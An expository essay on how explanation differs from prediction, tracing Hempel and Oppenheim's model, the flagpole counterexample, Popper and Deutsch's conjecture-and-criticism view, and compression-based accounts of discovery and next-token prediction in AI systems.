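# How humans, AI systems and the two together create explanatory knowledge, and how explaining differs from predicting

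## What an explanation is and why a good prediction can lack one

An explanation is an account of why or how something is so, and it lets us work out what would happen if things were different. A prediction is a statement of what someone will observe, whatever method produced it. The same theory often yields both, so they are easy to confuse. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about how the two relate. The argument now matters in practice because AI systems predict a great deal, and people disagree about whether these systems can explain any of what they predict, let alone create new explanations.

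Planetary astronomy supplies the standard contrast. Between 1609 and 1619 Johannes Kepler published three laws, which he had worked out from Tycho Brahe's observations. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of the orbital period grows in proportion to the cube of the orbit's size. Anyone who knows where Mars is tonight can use these laws to compute where it will be next year. Kepler did speculate about a magnetic force from the Sun, but the laws do not depend on it and contain no reason for the ellipse. Isaac Newton gave one in 1687: if every body attracts every other with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, a planet bound to the Sun has to follow an ellipse. His account also covers cases that Kepler's laws leave open. Around a Sun twice as massive, a planet on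 an orbit of the Earth's size would complete its year in about 258 days instead of 365. Kepler's laws make no mention of mass, so nobody could get that number from them. And the same attraction accounts for the tides and for falling bodies, which Newton did not need in order to predict Mars. (Researchers have lately trained neural networks on orbits to find out which of the two kinds of knowledge results.)

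### Laws, conditions and the symmetry thesis

Most later discussion of explanation starts from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948). In one of its examples, the mercury in a thermometer plunged into hot water drops for a moment and then climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Hempel and Oppenheim sort this account into statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ (the tube is glass, it holds mercury, the water is hot), and statements of general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ (how much glass and mercury expand, how poorly glass conducts heat). Together these statements form the *explanans*, the part that explains. The sentence E that describes the event is the *explanandum*.

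The explanation is sound only if E follows logically from the explanans and the derivation needs at least one general law. The explanans must also be true and, in principle, testable by observation or experiment. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model (*nomos* is Greek for law). It applies to explanations of laws as well as events. For example, Galileo's law of free fall follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the Earth.

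These requirements don't depend on when someone puts the argument together, so Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logic. We call the argument an explanation if E has already happened when someone supplies the laws and conditions, and a prediction if someone derives E from them before it happens. This is the symmetry thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates the model with a forecast, deriving Mars's future position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. By this standard, a driver who blames a crash on a burst tire has not yet explained it, because nobody could have predicted the crash from the tire and the speed alone.

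The model depends heavily on what counts as a law. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, compared the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the statement that all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Both may be true, but the gas law helps explain why a given cylinder of oxygen expanded, while a seat on the board does not explain why anyone is bald. The two also differ in cases that never occurred. Oxygen that stayed cold would have expanded if someone had heated it, but a man with a full head of hair would not have lost it by joining the board. Hempel conceded that he could not define a law without using such what-if statements or the idea of explanation itself. The model therefore relied on knowledge of what would happen otherwise but did not analyze it.

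Hempel also split the symmetry thesis in two. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, arguing that information which gives no reason to expect an event does not show why it occurred. He thought the converse, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, was "open to question". Measurements can give excellent grounds for expecting a metal's electrical resistance to rise with its temperature without explaining the rise. His example of Galileo's gunners shows what such a prediction lacks. The gunners knew from practice that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. Galileo derived this from his theory of projectiles, on which the range varies with the sine of twice the elevation. The derivation gives the reason for the gunners' rule. It also shows that shots at equal angles above and below 45 degrees, such as 50 and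 40, land at the same distance, which Galileo thought perhaps nobody had ever observed.

Even the half that Hempel defended has had critics. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that a patient's earlier syphilis explains his paresis, a form of paralysis, although only a small share of syphilis patients develop it and no doctor could have predicted that this one would. On some later statistical accounts, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even an unlikely outcome is explained once all the factors relevant to its probability are specified. If these accounts are right, someone may have a good explanation and still predict single events poorly.

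### The flagpole and its shadow

The most damaging counterexample to the symmetry thesis involves a flagpole and its shadow. Suppose the pole is 10 m high and stands on level ground, with the Sun 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow's length equals the pole's height divided by the tangent of the Sun's elevation. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the shadow is 10 m long. This derivation meets every condition of the model, and it explains the shadow's length.

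The calculation also works in reverse. From a 10 m shadow, the same Sun and the same law, it follows that the pole is 10 m high. The conditions hold again, and a surveyor could rely on the result, but nobody would accept the shadow as the reason the pole has that height. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, who devised this objection, also used the Empire State Building as an example. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2018), in *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*, do the calculation in both directions. With an angle of 60 degrees, a height of 1,454 feet gives a distance of 839.5 feet along the ground, and that distance gives a height of 1,454 feet.

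The difference between the two directions shows when someone changes one of the lengths. If someone saws 2 m off the pole, the shadow shrinks to 8 m. If someone shortens the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end, the pole stays as it was. Setting a quantity from outside in this way is called an *intervention*, and the causal view of explanation rests on it. More data would not show which length depends on the other, because a million pairs of poles and shadows would fit the equation equally well whichever length one computed from the other.

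Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, gives more examples of predictions that do not explain. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading allows one to predict a storm but does not cause it; atmospheric conditions cause both. Long before Newton, mariners could forecast the tides from the position and phase of the Moon. They could have used that regularity as a law in arguments that fit Hempel and Oppenheim's model, but they had no explanation of the tides and did not claim one. Another example is the argument that John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, no man who takes them becomes pregnant, and therefore Jones does not become pregnant. The premises can be true and the logic is valid, but the pills make no difference to whether Jones becomes pregnant.

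Salmon argues that the failed derivations fail because they do not cite causes. The flagpole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Khalifa and colleagues object that causes cannot account for every case, because some explanations cite none and still run in only one direction. For example, at every moment there are two exactly opposite points on the equator with the same temperature. Let D(x) be the temperature at a point x minus the temperature at the opposite point. If D is positive at x, it is negative at the opposite point, and since temperature varies continuously along the equator, D must be zero somewhere in between. This explanation rests on a theorem about continuous functions, and nobody would explain the theorem by the temperatures. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the direction of an explanation lies in the inference, although they allow that one class of cases does require causal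 concepts. Both sides agree about the flagpole. Their disagreement matters most for mathematics, where people look for explanations but there are no causes to find.

### When the false model predicts better

In the flagpole case the prediction at least rests on a true law. Statistics supplies a more awkward case, in which the analyst predicts better with a model that she knows to be false. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces this to the make-up of prediction error. Suppose the analyst fits a model to a sample and uses it to predict a new observation. The squared error that she should expect is a sum:

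expected error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

The noise would remain even if she had the true model with exactly the right numbers. Bias is the error that comes from using a model of the wrong form. Estimation variance arises because she estimates the model's numbers from a limited sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different ones. Someone who wants to explain tries above all to remove the bias, since a biased model misrepresents the process under study. For prediction, only the total error matters, so it can be better to accept some bias if doing so reduces the variance by more.

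Let the noise variance be 1 and let the analyst have 50 observations. One of the variables that affect the outcome has a variance of 1, is independent of the others, and raises the outcome by 0.1 for each unit. If she leaves it out, her model is false, and the omission adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01 to the expected error. If she keeps it, she has to estimate its effect from 50 observations, which adds about 1/50 = 0.02. The false model wins by about 0.01. That is a small margin next to noise of 1, but in a model with dozens of such weak variables the margins add up. Shmueli cites a general condition for linear models, on which leaving out *q* variables lowers the expected error when

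*qσ*² > *β*₂′*X*₂′(*I* − *H*₁)*X*₂*β*₂

Here *σ*² is the noise variance, and the right-hand side measures the variation in the sample's outcomes that comes from the omitted variables and that the remaining variables cannot capture. In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Omitting variables therefore improves prediction when the data are noisy, the effects are weak, the sample is small, or the variables are so strongly correlated that the remaining ones can substitute for the omitted one.

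If someone raised the omitted variable by one unit, the outcome would rise by 0.1, but the smaller model implies that it wouldn't change. So the smaller model predicts better but is less useful for working out what would happen if things were different.

This gap closes as data accumulate. At 100 observations the two models predict equally well, and at 1,000 the error from estimation has fallen to 0.001 and the true model predicts better. Against a system with enormous amounts of data, Shmueli's arithmetic is therefore a weaker argument than the flagpole example, which does not depend on sample size.

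Explaining and predicting can also call for different measurements. Shmueli describes a study of what determines the final price in 461 eBay coin auctions. The study left out the number of bidders because that number is itself a result of the bidders' choices and would have made the causal question harder to answer. But someone forecasting the price during an auction should use it. A wrong theory can also remain useful for a very long time. Navigators relied on Ptolemaic astronomy, which puts the Earth at the center, well after astronomers had given it up.

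Shmueli advises treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate scales and reporting where a model falls on each. Prediction can still help someone looking for explanations. If a flexible model with no theory behind it predicts much better than the best available theory, the theory misses some pattern in the data. If the model predicts no better, there may be few patterns left to find.

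### Holding, passing on and creating an explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim's account starts with laws that somebody has already supplied. Finding those laws involves three kinds of inference. *Deduction* derives what must be true if the premises are true. *Induction* goes from observed cases to a general rule or to the next case. *Abduction*, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, goes from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it.

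All three kinds of inference appear in the history of the barometer, which Hempel recounts for a different purpose. Lift pumps could not raise water more than about 34 feet above the surface of a well. One could infer by induction that the next pump would fail at the same height. Evangelista Torricelli asked why and, by abduction, proposed that air has weight, that it presses on the water in the well, and that it can push water up the pipe only until the column's pressure equals the air's. He then deduced that mercury, which is about 14 times as heavy as water, should stand at 34/14 feet, or a little under two and a half feet, and it did. A few years later, Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme, where there is less air overhead, and found that the column was shorter, as Torricelli's proposal implied.

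Only the abductive step introduced something new, and logic helps least with that step. Peirce's pattern starts with a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Because A already appears in the premises, the pattern gives a reason to take a hypothesis seriously once someone has thought of it, but doesn't explain how anyone thinks of it.

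Bromberger approached this difficulty by examining the verb "explain". We say that a theory explains the behavior of gases, that someone explained something to somebody, and that Newton explained the tides. Salmon reports that the last use means Newton became able to explain the tides through his own efforts. The three uses roughly match three things a person or a machine might do. To *hold* an explanation is to have it and be able to use it, to *transmit* one is to pass it to someone who lacked it, and to *create* one is to produce it without having received it.

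Bromberger also described a person who needs an explanation and has none. This person knows that the question of why a kettle hums just before the water boils has a right answer, but he cannot think of one that survives his own objections, so he has to come up with a new one. If he didn't know the height of Kilimanjaro, by contrast, he could list candidates, any whole number of feet between 100 and 30,000, and would have to choose among them.

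A fluent account of the tides, from a student or a language model, shows at most that an explanation has been passed on. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, repeats a stock example of a child who hears that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows the cause and can repeat it, but cannot explain how bad wiring starts a fire. Wei treats understanding as a matter of degree, with the child at or near the bottom, students higher up and experts at the top. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, distinguishes grasping a correct explanation from pragmatic understanding, which consists in learned skill of the kind Galileo's gunners had in abundance. Stuart also allows that a person, a team or an algorithm could understand, though he argues that no current or near-future algorithm has pragmatic understanding.

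Evidence that an explanation was created has to meet a higher standard, and there are three kinds. One is novelty relative to the inputs, meaning that the person or system had not already taken in the explanation. A student who works out Torricelli's idea unaided has created it in this sense, even though it has long been known, but a machine that takes it from its training text has not. Such novelty is hard to establish for a system trained on much of the internet.

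Another requirement is that an explanation has survived criticism so far, by argument or experiment. Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation to be true, and accepted that one overturned by later evidence was never correct. Taken strictly, that rules out Newton's theory, which gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. Khalifa and colleagues require only approximate truth. Surviving criticism so far is a weaker requirement than truth or approximate truth, but people can check it at the time.

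The last is *reach*, an explanation's ability to solve problems it was not made for. Torricelli's idea about pumps, for example, also held on a mountain. Even an accurate summary of the available data usually has little reach.

People who study how such explanations come about hold four main views. The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that they come only from guesses that have survived criticism, and that good ones are hard to vary while still explaining what they are meant to explain. The compression view, which Wei mentions in passing, holds that understanding something means having a compact representation from which one can recover the relevant facts, so a system that predicts and compresses something well enough has explained it. The causal view holds that explaining requires knowing what interventions would do, which observation alone does not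 always reveal. The search view holds that discovery means exploring a space of possible explanations using good rules of thumb, and that a machine can do it.

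## The view that explanations come only from conjecture and criticism

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that people create theories by guessing and then looking for what is wrong with the guess, never by deriving them from the facts. The physicist David Deutsch has extended this into an account of what people are and what AI systems lack. He sets it out most fully in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and applies it to AI in "Creative Blocks", an *Aeon* essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in a shorter form.

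### From one problem to the next

Popper abbreviated the process as P₁ → TT → EE → P₂. It starts with a problem (P₁), such as an observation that conflicts with an accepted theory. Someone proposes a tentative theory (TT) to solve it. Then people try to eliminate errors (EE) by argument or experiment, and whatever survives raises a new problem (P₂).

In the 19th century, for example, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allowed. They conjectured that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury, but they looked for it and did not find it. In 1915 Einstein proposed that mass curves space and time, which accounted for the extra turning. His theory also implied that starlight bends by a definite amount as it passes the Sun. Astronomers could have refuted this during the eclipse of 1919, but they measured roughly the bending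 he had calculated. The new problem is that his theory does not fit with quantum theory, and physicists are still looking for a theory of quantum gravity.

Popper argued that nobody could have derived general relativity from the figures for Mercury's orbit, which were available for more than fifty years before 1915 and contain nothing about curved space. No finite list of observations entails a general law, because infinitely many laws fit the same list but give different predictions for the next case. Nobody can observe first and theorize later, because deciding what to record takes a theory of what matters. Evidence can still serve as criticism, because a law is false if one reliable observation contradicts it. It does not matter where a conjecture comes from. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, gives the example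 of Anaxagoras, who guessed around 450 BC that the stars are distant suns.

Deutsch illustrates the point with calendars. He had seen thousands of dates, all with years beginning with 19, yet he was not surprised when the years began with 20. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that only a crude method would have failed here. A system that had learned from a longer run of dates, or had learned arithmetic, would have expected the year 2000. They are right that the example refutes only naive extrapolation. But any method that goes beyond its data needs assumptions about which patterns will continue, and for Deutsch those assumptions also come from conjecture.

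In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) makes a similar argument against Bayesian updating, the practice of revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. Someone who watches an elder cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for. Updating can help her choose among guesses or refine them, but it can't supply a new one.

### Hard to vary

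If any guess is allowed, criticism has to eliminate many bad ones, and experiments alone eliminate too few. In the Greek myth of the seasons, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves every year. The myth makes a testable prediction, that winter comes every year, and the prediction is correct. But one could replace Demeter with another god, or grief with anger, and the myth would fit the facts just as well. A Greek who learned that Australia has its summer during the northern winter could add that Demeter drives the warmth south. Deutsch calls such an explanation easy to vary and thinks people should reject it for that reason, usually without testing it.

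The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis leans 23.4 degrees away from the perpendicular to its orbit. At a latitude of 50 degrees north, this puts the noon Sun 63.4 degrees high at the June solstice and 16.6 degrees high at the December solstice. A low Sun spreads the same light over more ground, so the light on each square meter is proportional to the sine of the Sun's height. The sine is 0.89 in June and 0.29 in December, about a threefold difference. With an upright axis there would be no difference. The same calculation gives the reverse at 50 degrees south, so anyone who accepts this explanation must also accept that Australia's seasons are opposite. Elton points out that the size of the tilt is a free parameter, but astronomers can measure it independently of temperature, and the rest of the explanation follows from geometry.

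The same geometry implies that the Sun does not set at midsummer north of about 66.6 degrees latitude, and that Mars, whose axis leans about 25 degrees, has seasons too. Neither fact is needed to explain winters in Greece. Deutsch attributes this reach to the explanation's being hard to vary. If geometry fixes an explanation's details, they hold wherever the geometry does. He does not think simplicity gives an explanation reach, and he rejects Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest account. "Demeter did it," for example, is very simple but easy to vary.

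### Attempts to make the criterion exact

Deutsch gave examples of the criterion but no measure of it, and Elton proposes two. *Internal variability* is how much a model can change without changing its predictions, as with the exchangeable gods. Elton would measure it by the size of the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data equally well. Neural networks do badly on this measure because networks that start from different random settings can reach the same accuracy through different internal computations. *External variability* is how much a model has to change before it fits data of a new kind. Elton would measure it by the length of the shortest program that turns the trained model into the best model of the new data. Nobody can compute that length exactly, and Elton knew of no easy way to compute the size of the Rashomon set for a large network. Elton also treats both explanations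 and predictive models as functions from observations to predictions, which sets aside the distinction that matters most to Deutsch, between explaining and predicting.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a formula. They work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and want a way to choose between rival accounts of the same network. They score an explanation *E* by

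hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc(*E*) is the probability of the observed data if *E* is true and *k*(*E*) is the complexity of *E*, for instance the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An explanation is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum, so that no small edit to its symbols raises the score. Suppose that someone adds a patch that takes 10 bits to write down. If the patch raises the log accuracy by 4 bits, the score falls by 6 and the original stands. If it raises the log accuracy by 15 bits, the patched version wins, and the original was not hard to vary.

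The myth fails this test, though not quite for Deutsch's reason. Replacing Demeter with a goddess whose name is equally long leaves the score unchanged. Deleting her, so that only "winter comes every twelve months" remains, raises the score, because the shorter text predicts just as well. But that sentence explains nothing, and neither does the rule of Galileo's gunners that a cannon shoots farthest at 45 degrees, which also scores well. So the formula penalizes unnecessary detail but does not distinguish an explanation from a compact prediction. It also leaves out reach. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a patched explanation should do worse on new observations, but Acc(*E*) covers only the data used to fit the explanation.

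The number of edits needed to change an explanation also depends on the notation. In a language with one symbol for "Demeter grieves" and one for "the axis leans", replacing either takes a single edit. Changing the language shifts *k* by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can exceed the difference between two short rivals, and knowing the limit doesn't settle which explanations are neighbors. Elton notes a related difficulty, that any explanation can be turned into any other unless someone restricts the permitted variants. Deutsch could reply that we should vary the content, not the wording, by asking what each detail contributes and whether the rest of our knowledge allows a substitute. I think that describes how scientists use the criterion, but only someone who already understands the explanation can apply it this way, and nobody has turned it into a calculation.

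The formula also conflicts with Deutsch's rejection of induction. Many Bayesians give a hypothesis of complexity *k* a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. With logarithms to base 2, hv(*E*) is then the logarithm of the probability of *E* given the data, up to a constant, and a hard-to-vary explanation is one that is more probable than its neighbors. Deutsch denies that there is any criterion of probable truth for explanations. Popper had argued that scientists do not look for the most probable theory. A theory of both planets and tides can't be more probable than the part about planets alone, yet scientists prefer it because it covers more. A follower of Popper can accept the accuracy term, since a theory that makes the observed data very improbable is open to criticism, but can't treat the total as a reason to believe the theory.

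### Where the guesses come from

Popper left the origin of conjectures to psychologists. Deutsch concedes that nobody knows how people make them, although he expects the answer to be fairly simple, because humans can make conjectures and apes cannot, yet human and ape DNA differ little. This is a serious gap in a theory about how people create knowledge. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader says that creativity is just search, guided by experience of similar problems. Another replies that this is about as helpful as saying that dark matter is just physics. Deutsch grants that the quest for understanding is a search "in the broadest sense", but one without a fixed objective, because people revise their aims as they go.

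In *Explanatory Learning*, Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022) built an early system on Popper's scheme and had to find a way to fill the gap. They tested it in an artificial world called Odeen, made up of rows of six places. Each place is empty or holds a red or blue square or pyramid, and pyramids point up or down, so there are 7⁶ = 117,649 possible rows. In each game a secret rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", labels each row green or red. The system is given 32 labeled rows and has to label 1,176 others.

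It consists of two neural networks, which the researchers trained on 1,438 other games and their rules. The *conjecture generator* proposes rules in words. The *interpreter* takes a rule and a row and outputs a label. In a new game, the generator proposes 300 rules, the interpreter applies each one to the 32 rows, and the system keeps the rule that gets the most rows right. As Deutsch's account requires, the system accepts or rejects each rule whole and never adjusts one to fit.

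The researchers counted a rule as found if a system's labels matched the true rule more closely than any other rule. By this standard, the Popperian system found 880 of 1,132 new rules, or 77.7%. A network of similar size trained to label rows directly found 15.6%, and one also trained to write out the rule found 22.5%. Both networks labeled about 90% of the rows correctly, compared with 98% for the Popperian system. They predicted fairly well but usually did not find the rule, and the rule that the second network wrote out was right in only 3.5% of games. The researchers also left the phrase "exactly two" out of the training rules but included "exactly one" and "at least two". The Popperian system found 40% of the 72 test rules that contained the omitted phrase, and the other networks found 4% and none.

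This is good evidence that keeping guesses separate from their criticism helps, at least in a small world. It is weaker evidence about creating explanations, because the system never had to invent a concept. Every secret rule came from a grammar of about 25,000 rules that the researchers had written, so an exhaustive search would have found them all. The researchers also made sure that only one rule fitted the 32 rows.

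The generator also learned to guess by training on examples of data paired with rules. Deutsch says this kind of training cannot yield new ideas. He could reply that the generator only recombines old ideas, but he would then need to explain how recombining differs from creating, which he has not done so far.

### People as universal explainers

Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can create any explanation that can be created. He says he proved from quantum theory in the 1980s that a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes, given enough time and memory. The brain is a physical object, so he concludes that some program could do what it does, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that thinks as people do, must be possible. He also argues that any computer with a universal set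 of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other, so people can think whatever an AGI could think, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove.

The step from computing to explaining needs a further argument. A patient clerk with enough paper could carry out every operation of a theorem-proving program by hand without understanding the proof. In the online critique *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), morningstar-daemon likens Deutsch's claim to saying that all general-purpose computers are equally capable, although their memory and speed differ. Deutsch answers that people could add memory and computing power. The critic counters that a radically augmented person would have a different kind of intelligence, so the claim would no longer be about humans as they are.

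It is also hard to see what would count against the claim. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer brought up the many adults who fail basic reading tasks and asked whether people who could never have devised a quantum algorithm refute the theory. Deutsch replied that if the share is 24% of the population, the cause is "definitely not hardware" and must be the ideas these people have acquired. He similarly says that prehistoric people had the capacity for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing because their cultures trained them not to. Both explanations may be true, but together they let him attribute any failure to ideas rather than hardware. His best defense is that the claim follows from computational universality, which physics could in principle refute. If an AI system produced a theory that kept passing tests, but able people with ample time and every aid still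 could not understand it, that would also count against the claim.

Deutsch does not think that better AI programs bring AGI any closer. In 2012 he wrote that AGI research had made "no progress whatever" in sixty years. He gave the example of a program meant to explain dark matter. If its programmers listed the acceptable answers in advance, none would be new, because the programmers would already have created them. In 2019 he said that every improvement in chess engines since 1948 had come from restricting them more narrowly to moves that serve a fixed goal, whereas an AGI could decide to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game.

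Deutsch's dark matter argument shows less than he wants. A programmer need not list the answers if she can state how to criticize them, and one reader on LessWrong pointed out that a program could check hypotheses about dark matter against existing data. Deutsch could reply that many bad explanations would pass this check, and that no one knows how to program the rest of the criticism. That gives a reason to expect difficulty, but it does not prove that such programs lead nowhere. Both essays also predate today's language models, whose developers do not specify the acceptable answers one by one. Some of Deutsch's followers apply the view to these models anyway. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that scaling them up improves pattern recognition but "does not create explanatory universality".

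### Whether Deutsch has conceded a test

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch argued that no one can test for thinking the way they test other software. The Turing test, in which a judge converses with a program and tries to tell whether it is a person, needs a judge who can think. He argued that a program that keeps the judge unsure for longer is better at keeping judges unsure, but not necessarily closer to being a person. He considers independence of mind essential, but thought a test for it would be absurd, like an exam in disobedience. Still, he expected that "we'll know an AGI when we see one".

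Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pressed Deutsch on this in Berlin on 24 September 2025. Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* relates that Altman had named *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favorite book, and that his host then surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including why it chose that problem, though it "still just looked like a language model output". According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Deutsch agreed that this would be a definitive test. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports only that he accepted it as convincing evidence. Both outlets paraphrase his answer, but The Decoder quotes part of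 his reason, which is that we know people to be general intelligences "by telling their story", because human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations.

I think he conceded that behavior can be evidence, but not that the kind of test he had rejected exists. Nobody has a solution to quantum gravity, so developers could not train a system toward one, and physicists would have to judge the system's theory by criticizing it. Failure would not show that the system can't create explanations, since every human physicist has failed so far. His answer also agrees with Popper's account, on which "this system creates explanations" is itself a conjecture about what lies behind the output, and people can criticize it like any other.

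Deutsch's concession still matters because it makes his claim about current AI one that evidence could overturn. If he would accept the result from a language model, he can't also hold that being a language model rules it out. Quantum gravity is a good test because no solution can have been in the training text, but a smaller unsolved problem would have the same advantage. The story is the weaker part of Altman's proposal, since a model trained on scientists' memoirs could write a convincing account of work it never did. A record of the conjectures it had actually tried and dropped would be better evidence.

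## The view that predicting well enough amounts to explaining

Deutsch treats prediction and explanation as different achievements, but many people who build AI systems think that good enough prediction becomes explanation. Data contain patterns because something produced the data. The shortest description that reproduces the data has to use every pattern in them. On this view, that description therefore captures whatever produced the data, and learning to predict is progress toward finding it.

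### Counting in bits

Suppose a lamp shines out to sea through a gap in a turning screen. A sailor writes down 1 for every second in which she sees the light and 0 for every second in which she doesn't. After 1,000 seconds, she wants to send the record ashore in as few binary digits, or bits, as possible. Sending every digit would take 1,000 bits. But the light is visible for three seconds, then hidden for seven, over and over. If that rule takes 60 bits to write down and is always right, she can send those 60 bits instead.

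If she misjudges a random 10% of the seconds, the rule no longer matches the whole record, and she has to send the exceptions too. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an event that had probability *p*, so a second in which the rule is right takes 0.152 bits and a second in which it is wrong takes 3.32. That adds 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32 ≈ 469 bits to the rule, for a total of about 529, so a rule that is wrong one time in ten still shortens the message by almost half.

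Jorma Rissanen turned this bookkeeping into a general method in 1978, called minimum description length. In *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis *H* for data *D* is the one that minimizes

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

where *L*(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of the data when encoded with its help. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi's score for hard-to-vary explanations is this sum with the sign reversed.) The sailor's two terms are 60 and 469. Suppose she notices that most of her mistakes come when the boat rolls, and 100 more bits about the rolling cut the errors to 5%. The total falls to 160 + 286 = 446, so the longer rule is better. Listing all 100 mistakes inside the rule would remove the errors as well, but the list would cost about as much as it saved.

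The same code links compression to prediction. If a forecaster's penalty for each digit is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability she gave that digit before seeing it, her penalties add up to exactly the length of the encoded record, as *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows. Developers train language models with the same penalty. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training lowers the penalty for the tokens that follow.

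### A predictor that considers every program

Ray Solomonoff took this idea to its limit in 1964. His method considers every program for a general-purpose computer and gives shorter programs more weight. The probability of a string of digits *x* is

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. This is the chance that the computer prints *x* when someone feeds it the results of coin tosses. The probability that the next digit is 1 is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the method as a union of Occam's razor with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence.

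If some 60-bit program produces the digits, however irregular they look, the method guesses wrong fewer than 60 times in all, even over an endless sequence, and nobody has to tell it what kind of pattern to look for. This is because *M* never falls below 2⁻⁶⁰, so the losses (−log₂ of the probability given to each true digit) never total more than 60 bits. Each wrong guess gives the true digit a probability below one half and so adds more than 1 bit to that total.

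The guarantee covers only predictions. The sailor's rule forecasts the lamp perfectly, but she can't use it to work out what she would see if the motor that turns the screen ran twice as fast. A defender of the view would answer that 1,000 seconds of one lamp is too little data. If the record covered many lamps with different motors, and nights on which the keepers changed the speed, the shortest program would have to include the screen, the gap and the motor. Similarly, replacing Kepler's laws with Newton's theory shortens the program only a little when the data cover the planets alone, but a great deal once they include tides, comets and falling bodies. So "well enough" has to mean predicting well across many different situations, and a learner's data may not include them.

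### Discovery as compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) used this way of counting bits to describe what drives a discoverer. He writes that the compressed version of data "can be viewed as its simplifying explanation". His ideal agent stores everything it observes and keeps trying to compress the record. Its reward is the number of bits it saves, and it chooses actions that it expects will help it save more. By this measure, the sailor gets a reward of 940 bits when she replaces her table with the errorless rule, and none for watching the lamp after that.

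A dark room bores such an agent because there is nothing left to compress. A screen full of random noise also bores it, because noise can't be compressed, even though every frame is surprising by the usual measures. The agent looks for data that it cannot compress yet but expects to learn to. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large improvement in compression a discovery. His examples are Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that compresses observations of falling apples and much else, and general relativity, which compresses the remaining deviations from Newton's predictions. He says explicitly that the framework sets a goal and leaves open how the agent reaches it, so, like Deutsch's account, it doesn't explain where new ideas come from.

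### Predicting what people write

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, applied the argument to text in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*. He disagreed when the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that a system trained to predict the next token might match people but not surpass them. According to Metacast's transcript, Sutskever said that predicting the token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of the token". He added that a good enough model could probably extrapolate to what a person of great insight would say, even if no such person exists.

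Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has made a more general claim. The blogger Daniel Miessler quotes him as saying that any well-posed problem "is isomorphic to 'predict the next token of the answer'", meaning that the two have the same structure. Predicting the next token can therefore require any amount of knowledge. If a text reads "High water at Dover on 3 March 2031 will be at", the next token is part of a time of day, and only a system that can work out tides will reliably get it right.

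Both arguments concern what perfect prediction would require. They do not show that training achieves it, and the bit count suggests one reason it might not. In the sailor's noisy record, 469 of the 529 bits encode her mistakes and only 60 encode the lamp. In text, too, most of the bits probably come from the writer's choice of words and very few from whether the tides are right, so a model can improve its average for a long time by learning style. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, describes a good scientific diagram as a code that discards irrelevant detail and keeps the structure that people need for inference. A next-token predictor is also scored on the irrelevant detail.

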